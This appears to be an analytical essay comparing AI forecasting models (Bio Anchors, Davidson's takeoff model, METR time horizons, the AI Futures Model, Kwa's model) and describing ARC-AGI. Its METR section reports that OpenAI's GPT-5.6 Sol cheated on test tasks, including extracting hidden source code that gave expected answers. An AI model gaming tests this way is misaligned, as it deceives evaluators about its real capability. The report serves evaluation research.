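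With more realistic limits on investment but no automation, the crossing takes about 12 years. Automation cuts that to about five years. Davidson then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the model many times with randomly varied inputs, and got a median of about three years. The median is lower partly because AGI was easier to reach in many of the runs, which leaves less room for a large gap. The crossing takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth.

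Davidson's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years before Cotra's, even though he used the same distribution for the compute requirement. The difference comes from higher spending, help from automation and the possibility of reaching full automation sooner by running models on huge numbers of chips. He expected superintelligence less than a year after AGI.

The forecast is sensitive to the shape of the curve, partly because of a quirk in the code. If a forecaster raises the requirement for the hardest tasks from 10^36 to 10^39 effective FLOP and leaves the 20% requirement at 10^32, the easy tasks should be unaffected. But the code stretches the whole curve, so the requirement for 5% automation falls more than tenfold, to about 3 × 10^29. As a result, the investment boom starts about two and a half years earlier, even though the forecaster only revised the requirement for tasks that AI won't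 do until much later.

### GATE: putting investment inside the model

In Davidson's model, investment grows at rates he chose by judgement. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) instead calculates how much investment would be worthwhile.

Its inputs include the existing stock of chips, the returns to research, and how easily AI labour can replace human labour. The user also sets the gate, which is how much effective compute AI would need to do every task. In each simulated year, training compute and algorithms determine which tasks AI can do, and other chips run the AI workers that do them. These workers raise output, and the simulated economy can consume the extra output or invest some of it in more chips. The model solves for the split that leaves people best off over time, so a large enough future benefit can justify enormous spending long before AI has automated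 most work. It outputs paths for automation, economic growth, wages and investment.

GATE is better for comparing scenarios than for predicting a date. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes GATE as a framework and says realistic predictions would require further work, including calibration with real-world data. GATE adds an economy to the earlier models but provides no new evidence about how much effective compute the gate requires.

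### How the growth rates held up

By early 2026, most forecasters thought Cotra's median was far too late. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander asked what had gone wrong. He drew on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the inputs to Davidson's model with Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025.

Cotra and Davidson had done well on spending and chip prices. They had ignored the lengthening of training runs, which mattered a little. Their large error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year when Epoch's estimate was threefold. According to Alexander, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while the real figure was 10.7-fold. At a constant rate, the time to cross a 10,000-fold gap would be

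log(10,000) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 7.2 years, or

log(10,000) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 3.9 years.

The 3.6 is probably a mistake. In the Epoch data, 3.6 is the growth of physical compute alone, and multiplying it by 3.0 gives the total of about 10.7. Crox's own figure for the original growth of effective compute in Davidson's model was about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the crossing takes ten years.

A rough check also supports the lower figure of 2.5-fold growth a year. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020, and Alexander describes the distance to AGI in Bio Anchors as twelve orders of magnitude. Growth of 2.5-fold a year would cover that distance by about 2050, close to Cotra's answer, while 3.6-fold would cover it by about 2042 and 10.7-fold by about 2032. Algorithmic progress explains most of the shortfall whichever original figure is right, about 58% of it on a logarithmic scale if the figure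 was 2.5 and 77% if it was 3.6.

Cotra had warned readers that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image models, which implies a rate of about 1.7-fold a year. She chose a slower rate because she expected researchers to make slower progress on a transformative model than on narrow benchmarks, which they can optimise directly. That adjustment accounts for about 30% of her error on a logarithmic scale, and the rest comes from the 1.7-fold figure.

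Epoch's threefold rate is also uncertain because it leaves out post-training and may suffer from selection bias. MIRI estimated catch-up progress at 16-fold a year or more.

### The recomputed dates

Sources give different AGI dates for the same model. Davidson reports a median of 2043, while Crox started from 2040, probably because 2043 is the median of many simulations and 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses. By 2022, Cotra's median had moved from the 2050s to 2040.

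The recomputed date is more confusing. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch's numbers. But Crox also changed the gate. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development. Davidson's curve requires far more effective compute for that than those systems had. Crox therefore lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, a 5,000-fold cut. (His base year for algorithms was 2022, not 2020, which makes a smaller difference.)

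| Inputs to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original best guesses | 2040 |
| Epoch's growth rates, original gate | Late 2034 |
| Original growth rates, lower gate | 2032 |
| Epoch's growth rates and lower gate | Late 2028 |

Crox's 2030 date is an average after considering slower and faster scenarios, which ranged from 2026 to 2035. Correcting only the growth rates moves the date by about five and a half years, and lowering only the gate moves it by eight.

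### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, rejected Bio Anchors long before anyone could check its growth rates. He argued that biology does not determine how much compute an AI needs, because evolution and engineers work so differently that the compute one used is no guide to what the other will need. He also expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. Nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing designs, but by 1920 engineers knew how to build one.

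He argued for a date earlier than the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra expected, or researchers would have decades to find something better.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism targeted assumptions Cotra's report explicitly did not make. An upper bound can be useful even if it rests on a crude comparison. If evolution produced human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers can plausibly do it with no more. Even the evolution anchor implied about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century.

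The blogger nostalgebraist objected instead that, although the report looked elaborate, its result depended mainly on one or two inputs that Cotra had guessed. He thought the main input was Moore's law, and that the model largely restated the assumption that this trend would continue. He mentioned almost in passing that Cotra had based the estimate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers.

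Alexander thinks nostalgebraist picked the wrong input but was broadly right, because a single input did ruin the forecast. Using a range of values for that input would have helped. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised Bio Anchors as overconfident because it used fixed values for chip prices and algorithmic efficiency. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance of AGI arriving as early as the typical forecast made in early 2026.

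Alexander mostly defends Cotra against Yudkowsky's objections. He argues that no new paradigm had appeared by February 2026 and that progress had stayed smooth and measurable. Trends sped up around 2024, when reasoning models began to use more inference compute, but he considers this too small to be the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. He concedes that Yudkowsky was right to expect earlier dates. He also says that the highest and lowest of the strange anchors roughly cancel out, and that the forecast barely changes if only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept.

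Critics of this defence reply that reasoning models are a good example of what Yudkowsky predicted. GPT-5 broke the pattern of hundredfold increases in training compute between GPT generations. Cotra's forecast depended on the relationship between training compute and ability, which had changed.

The size of that change supports Alexander's position. Epoch attributes a tenfold saving in pre-training compute to reasoning methods. That is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of growth at recent rates. The model can include a multiplier of that size in S, but it leaves out the extra inference compute because C counts only training compute.

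The critics have the better argument about the anchors. An estimate built from several rough guesses can be surprisingly accurate because some guesses are too high and others too low, but only if each one is roughly right. If five guesses are each wrong by about a factor of two in random directions, their product will typically be wrong by less than a factor of five. Two absurd estimates on opposite sides of a sensible one add no information, and they are a reason to distrust the method that produced them.

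Some also suspect that what seemed respectable in 2020 shaped Cotra's conclusion, and that she would have offset a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else. This is almost impossible to prove or refute, but when she moved her median to 2040, she did so mostly by changing inputs other than algorithmic progress, which shows how much freedom the model allowed. Alexander replies that she had little freedom in choosing a figure for algorithmic progress, because there was hardly any research to draw on.

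### Whether the gate was in the right place

Correcting the growth rates gives a date close to what forecasters now expect, which Alexander counts as a success for the method. But those expectations are also forecasts, and some come from people who reason about effective compute in the same way. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that AGI needs 10^36 effective FLOP, or any other specific amount.

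Even an accurate date would not settle the matter. Take Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms had improved threefold a year since 2020, its effective compute was about 1.2 × 10^29. At a constant 10.7-fold a year from there, with no help from automation, the largest run reaches

- 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP in 2028,
- 10^36 in early 2032,
- 10^40 in early 2036.

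The highest of these gates is 50 million times the lowest, yet the forecast dates are within eight years of each other. At this growth rate, each tenfold error in the gate shifts the date by about one year, compared with two and a half years at the 2.5-fold rate. Faster growth therefore makes the date less sensitive to the gate, so the arrival of AGI in, say, 2032 would be weak evidence that the forecaster had understood what AGI requires. A surge in research by AI would make the dates even harder to tell apart.

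Current effective compute is uncertain too. If algorithms have improved sixfold a year since 2020, Grok 4's effective compute is about 4 × 10^30 FLOP. If they have improved 16-fold a year, it is 5 × 10^32, which is beyond Davidson's 20% mark and Crox's gate for full automation. No one thinks Grok 4 could do all cognitive work, so either the 16-fold rate cannot apply both to the whole period and to the frontier, or the gates are too low. A law can require a company to report physical FLOP, but two competent analysts could disagree about effective FLOP by a factor of a thousand or more.

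The only direct evidence about the gate's position comes from the bottom of the curve, where AI has already automated some work. Crox's judgement of late-2024 systems suggests that Davidson's curve started too high, which would be a false fail at its lower end. But his 2.5% estimate was a guess, and he allowed for anything from 1% to 10%. He also extrapolated from that one point across more than five orders of magnitude to full automation. In his conservative scenario, with 1% automation in 2024 and a wider gap, the requirement is 10^35, only ten times lower than Davidson's.

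Davidson's gap allows a better test than a single gate for AGI. If researchers knew when AI could first do 20% of cognitive tasks, and later 50%, they could compare the growth in effective compute between those dates with his curve. He acknowledges that these shares will be hard to measure. The AI Futures Project has instead based its forecasts on the length of tasks AI can complete, which METR can measure on existing models.

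## Forecasts that wait for a length of task

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Several forecasters now expect AI to take over coding once the horizon is long enough. They have good data on how fast the horizon has grown, but they have to guess how long it needs to be.

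### How METR measures a horizon

METR first needs to know how long each task takes a person. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI and work as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. It estimates the length of tasks that lack reliable timings.

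METR then runs the AI six times on each task, and people review any runs that look like cheating. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, H is the 50% horizon, and k says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting P to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of H × 4^(−1/k).

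The two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's older set of tasks is 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Those two points give a k of about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about a fifth of tasks ten times as long as its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon would be about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, partly because a few broken tasks could change them greatly.

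A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. The AI is typically several times faster on tasks it completes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on the older set of tasks. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

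### The latest values and the measurement ceiling

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's next major model, and measured a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails.

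The uncertainty was already large below the ceiling. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy."

Cheating made matters worse. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

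| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that is a year and a half of progress. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals, so the horizon contributed little to that conclusion.

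Forecasters also disagree about the doubling time. The 2025 paper found that it had been about seven months since 2019. After enlarging its set of tasks in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates that March, so these figures may be slightly off. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project use 4 and 4.5 months.

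It isn't clear whether the faster rate will last. In late 2025 Kokotajlo expected it to slow because companies could not keep expanding reasoning training so quickly, the same reason Epoch AI gave.

### Clean tasks and real work

METR's tasks are neatly packaged, which Newman criticized in AI tests generally, and METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks. The people METR times also know little about the project beforehand. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

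In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company data to argue that this gap is enormous. On real tasks, he finds 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

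A constant gap of a factor of 33 would only delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October 2026. If that continues, a forecast based on the METR trend will place the gate far too early. However, the company's staff choose which tasks to give the AI, and they may choose harder ones as it improves, which would hide some of the progress in the company data.

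### From AI 2027 to the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress, in April 2025. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*50*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

The forecast behind it extended METR's trend to a *superhuman coder*, an AI as productive as a company that had 30 times as many programmers, all as good as its current best and working 30 times as fast. With median settings, the simpler of two versions gave a date of January 2027 if the horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. Lifland himself expected 2030.

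AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced that forecast in December 2025. With Lifland's median settings, it moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. The group attributes the five years to four changes:

- about two years to a smaller benefit from AI assistance before the gate;
- about one year to slower expected growth in compute and staff;
- about one year to including the compute that researchers need for experiments;
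- about one year to revised settings, mostly for the growth of the horizon.

The first change moved the forecast later, more because it corrected mistakes than because of new evidence about AI. The old forecast had wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated how much AI would help along the way.

The new model divides progress into three stages:

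| Stage | What opens it | What sets its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Automating coding | Already under way | Growth in compute and staff, current help from AI, and whether horizon doublings get easier |
| Automating research taste | Automated Coder | How much faster coding speeds up research, how good AI's taste is at the start, and how fast it improves |
| Self-improvement to superintelligence | Superhuman AI Researcher | Whether taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and how much compute is available |

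In the model, an *Automated Coder* can replace a company's whole coding staff. Using 5% of the company's compute, it must do as much as the human programmers could without AI. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder because it doesn't require a 30-fold speed advantage.

*Research taste* is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automating coding lets a company run experiments faster, but the supply of chips soon limits how many it can run, so choosing the right ones matters more. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* matches the best human researcher in taste and makes all the company's human researchers unnecessary.

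The last stage ends with superintelligence. In the model, this means an AI that is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Progress in this stage depends on whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. Suppose each doubling takes b times as long as the previous one. If the first takes a year and b is 0.7, the infinite series of doublings takes 1/(1 − 0.7) ≈ 3.3 years. If b is 1.2, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the total time has no limit.

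The old forecast used a b of about 0.7. The December 2025 model's median was 1.2, counting improvements in taste alone, but b was below 1 in 38% of its simulations. In the other simulations, more compute can still produce superintelligence, but more slowly. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance that it would arrive within three years. METR's horizon has no direct effect on these later stages.

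### Choosing the horizon for the first gate

The AI Futures Model uses the horizon as a gate. The forecaster chooses the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model extends METR's trend to that length and finds the effective compute at that point. Kokotajlo admits that the choice of horizon is very uncertain. In December 2025 he wondered whether one month would be enough, or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

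A month of full-time work is 167 hours. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reports that METR originally projected a 50% horizon of that length between late 2028 and early 2031. From 16 hours, it is log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 doublings away. The next table shows the wait for this and two longer horizons, with steady exponential growth:

| Required 50% horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | At 89 days each | At four months each | At seven months each |
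|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 3.4 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 months |
| One year of work | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| 100 years of work | 13.6 | 40 months | 54 months | 95 months |

Counting from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a one-month horizon arrives in early 2027 at the fastest doubling rate and in spring 2028 at the slowest. The choice of doubling time changes that date by 14 months, and it changes the date for a 100-year horizon by more than four and a half years.

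These are 50% horizons, and a company would be unlikely to replace its programmers with an AI that fails half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. Naam estimates from METR's chart that it is about four hours for Mythos Preview, which is nine doublings short of one year of work. At four months per doubling, reaching one year would take three years instead of the 28 months in the table.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one after seeing Opus 4.6. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the gate forward by about six months. The lower requirement and faster growth in the horizon together moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

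An even bigger disagreement is over the shape of the trend. Kokotajlo thinks the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. The natural reading of the horizon is that a company should use AI for shorter tasks and people for longer ones. An AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would then have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches.

METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, one of the curves that reach infinity at a finite date. Kokotajlo could still be right, because his curve could look exponential until shortly before it takes off. But his case rests on an argument about what the horizon means, and the measurements give it little support.

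The forecast date depends heavily on whether successive doublings get faster or slower. Suppose the first of the nine doublings to a one-year horizon takes four months. If each doubling then takes 10% less time than the last, all nine take about 25 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40. If each takes 10% more time, the nine take 54 months. The AI Futures Model applies the change to effective compute instead of calendar time, but the effect is similar. With Kokotajlo's other settings unchanged, switching to a purely exponential trend delayed the model's forecast for the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

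### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, leaves out the horizon and uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. He objected in particular to one of the 33, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", which determines whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier or harder. According to Kwa, changing this factor could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He suspects that the horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the factor precisely.

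Kwa predicts the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

f = σ(v(log CS − log E))

Here C is compute, S is algorithmic efficiency, and their product CS is effective compute. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly further progress automates the rest. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, so f approaches 100% but never reaches it.

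For the gain from automation, Kwa uses the lower limit in Davidson's model, a factor of 1/(1 − f), because he assumes that the tasks left to people set the pace. Human labour then goes 10 times as far when f is 90% and 100 times as far when it is 99%. A second equation feeds the gain back into algorithms:

rate of change of S = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research, and a higher β means that improvements become harder to find at a faster rate.

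Kwa assumes that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. For f to rise from 50% to 99%, effective compute must grow by a factor of 99^(1/v). He puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2, so the factor is between about 1,000 and 240 million. He starts with algorithms improving fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, which together increase effective compute 13-fold a year. If that rate stayed constant, the rise to 99% would take 2.7 to 7.5 years.

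In the full simulation, automation speeds up research and compute growth later slows, and the median date for 99% automation is 2032. Kwa describes several of his assumptions as deliberately conservative. For example, AI never does all the research, and its taste never separately speeds up progress. Even so, most of his simulations show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output by 2035.

The date is less sensitive to the growth of the horizon than the Automated Coder's date is. In Kwa's tests, β and v had the largest effects. Setting β at 0.9, near the top of its range, still gave 2034. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

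That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses, based on other forecasting models and on asking around. His model is also a simplification of the AI Futures Model, so the two are bound to agree to some extent. He had almost no history to test it on, because AI did little AI research before 2025. The model still depends on a guess about how capability turns into automated work, expressed through v and E instead of a required horizon. The advantage of v and E is that researchers could estimate them by studying what AI does at work.

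### Uplift as an alternative

*Uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds people up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made coding uplift their preferred gate in August. Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the part that AI adds, grows exponentially:

wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The wait is then 5 × log₂(19), or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in about May 2028.

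The required uplift affects the wait far less than a required time horizon does. The full AI Futures Model requires an uplift of about 32, which adds less than four months, while raising a required horizon from one month to 100 years adds more than three years at four months per doubling. The current uplift matters much more than the required one. If uplift is now 4, the wait is 13 months, and if it is only 1.04, the wait is 44 months.

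A METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks this estimate is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average speedup of 4 times.

Surveys like that are weak evidence. An earlier METR study found that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, among other problems, and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

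The AI Futures Project replies that constant exaggeration doesn't affect the doubling time. This is correct, but the earlier survey figure, 1.25, was a median from heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the later one was a geometric mean for a different model. Part of the growth may come from the change of method.

The group also tried revenue as a gate, reasoning that companies will pay much more for AI that can replace programmers. All three gates gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group found mildly encouraging. But they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen numbers to fit their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift formula before he chose his numbers. The agreement between the gates is therefore only weak evidence for those dates.

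Researchers can avoid relying on self-reports by comparing what people and AI achieve for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which both produce equal improvement. Below that budget, AI produces more improvement than people do. METR tried this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed, while six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best two achieved gains of only about 1% and 1.5%. The test covers one heavily optimised task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, but the metric measures research results directly.

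### The November 2026 revision

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed 11 weeks of interviews and access to the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the main result was that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by the company's combined benchmark score, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Users of its best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive.

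METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* notes that METR called this figure uncertain. If progress went from 1 to 1.9 times its earlier rate and AI caused 80% of that increase, AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

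Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) dramatically revised their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on the 1.7 figure. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed progress. They also put the chance that AI could do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

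| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

The last change is even larger than the difference in dates, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a later milestone than the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

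Part of the new forecast comes from keeping only the simulations in which AI speeds up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. Their median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. I would be wary of using that date in any forecast, because these simulations are extreme outcomes of a model that had just failed. If the model's equations are wrong, and not just its settings, the few simulations that fit may do so by chance. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

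The estimate of 1.7 is also uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. With an acceleration of 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI would have made progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

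Kwa's equations provide a rough check on the 1.7 figure. At his growth rates, if AI speeds up work on algorithms but not the growth of compute, algorithms must improve about 2.1 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. With α at 0.35, the top of his range, researchers would need an uplift of about 9, which is below the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. With α in the middle of the range, they would need about 35. So either labour matters more to AI research than Kwa assumed, or AI has contributed less than the 1.7 implies.

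In a later post, Kwa tries to infer researchers' uplift from how much code Anthropic produces, though he says others at METR disagree with his conclusion. One reader objected that code that is easier to produce lets a team test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Reactions to METR's assessment varied. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to a single report. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

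Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR publishes the data and code behind its time horizons, so anyone can check those calculations. Uplift is closer to what the forecasters want to know, but to assess it, outsiders depend on what a company lets an evaluator see and publish.

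## How the ARC-AGI tests work and how their scores rose

Companies train their models heavily on coding, so time horizons and uplift mostly measure how well AI does work it was trained on. ARC-AGI tests how well a system solves problems it wasn't prepared for. The idea comes from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which François Chollet wrote while he was a researcher at Google.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

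Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or training examples. A program can become superb at chess this way and still be unable to learn any other game. Chess skill is good evidence of intelligence in a human champion because nobody is born knowing chess. The champion must have used a general ability to learn it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, which may have become skilled without that ability.

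He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His full formula is long, but the core of it, for each task, is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience),

averaged over a range of tasks. *Priors* are what the system knows at the start, *experience* is the practice it gets, and *generalisation difficulty* is how far the test goes beyond what it has practised. If two systems with the same priors reach the same skill, and one needs ten examples while the other needs ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Skill at a task with nothing new in it counts for nothing.

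Measuring everything a system knows would be impractical, so Chollet's test tries to keep priors and experience roughly equal for all solvers. Each solver gets the same few examples of each puzzle, and the puzzles require only knowledge that nearly all people have. The puzzles must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise solve them in advance and build in the answers. The score can then be the percentage of puzzles solved.

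Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and it is now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he and Mike Knoop founded, runs it and two successors.

### A puzzle from the first version

Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle consists of coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver sees about three pairs of input and output grids and has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output. It then has to produce the output for a new input grid.

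In one of Chollet's examples, the input contains a red shape and a blue shape, and in the output the red shape has moved until it touches the blue one. The rule "move red towards blue until they touch" works for every pair of grids, while "move the red shape four cells down" might fit one pair but would fail on a pair with a different distance or direction. To apply the correct rule to the new grid, the solver has to choose the output's height and width and the colour of every cell. Chollet originally allowed three tries, and every cell must be right for an answer to count.

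To find the rule, the solver has to see a patch of red cells as an object that can move and bump into things. Developmental psychologists call basic assumptions like this *core knowledge*. Chollet's puzzles rely on four kinds:

- objects, which hold together, continue to exist when something covers them, and affect each other by contact;
- goals, because some pairs of grids look like the start and end of a purposeful action;
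- small numbers, including counting, comparing and simple addition;
- basic geometry, such as symmetry, rotation and being inside or outside a shape.

François Chollet left language and facts about the world out of the puzzles so that people and machines could compete fairly. He acknowledged that scientists don't know exactly which knowledge is innate, so the puzzles may not capture it correctly.

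### Public, semi-private and private tasks

A puzzle stops being new once it is published, so ARC Prize divides its tasks into sets. Anyone can study the *public* tasks and train a model on them. The *private* tasks are for competitions, in which entrants submit code that runs without internet access. The *semi-private* tasks are for commercial models such as OpenAI's. ARC Prize has to send these tasks to the company's own computers, where the model runs, so there is a small risk of a leak.

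ARC-AGI-1 has 800 public tasks, 100 private ones and, since mid-2024, 100 semi-private ones. Keeping tasks private doesn't fully protect them, because entrants who change a program and see its score rise can learn a little about the hidden tasks. All four competitions from 2020 to 2024 used the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that the competitions disclosed about 10,000 scores on them.

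### What the second version made harder

Chollet and colleagues also found that about half of the private tasks were vulnerable to brute force. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private tasks, but all the entries combined solved 49%. Most of the successful programs tried huge numbers of combinations of simple operations until one fitted the examples, which a fast computer can do without anything like human reasoning.

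ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grid format but usually combines several rules in one task. In one task, the solver colours each shape to match the coloured rectangle with the same number of holes. In another, the solver stacks shapes at one side of the grid, and the colour of their outlines determines which side. In some tasks, the position of each object depends on the one before, so the solver has to work through the steps in order.

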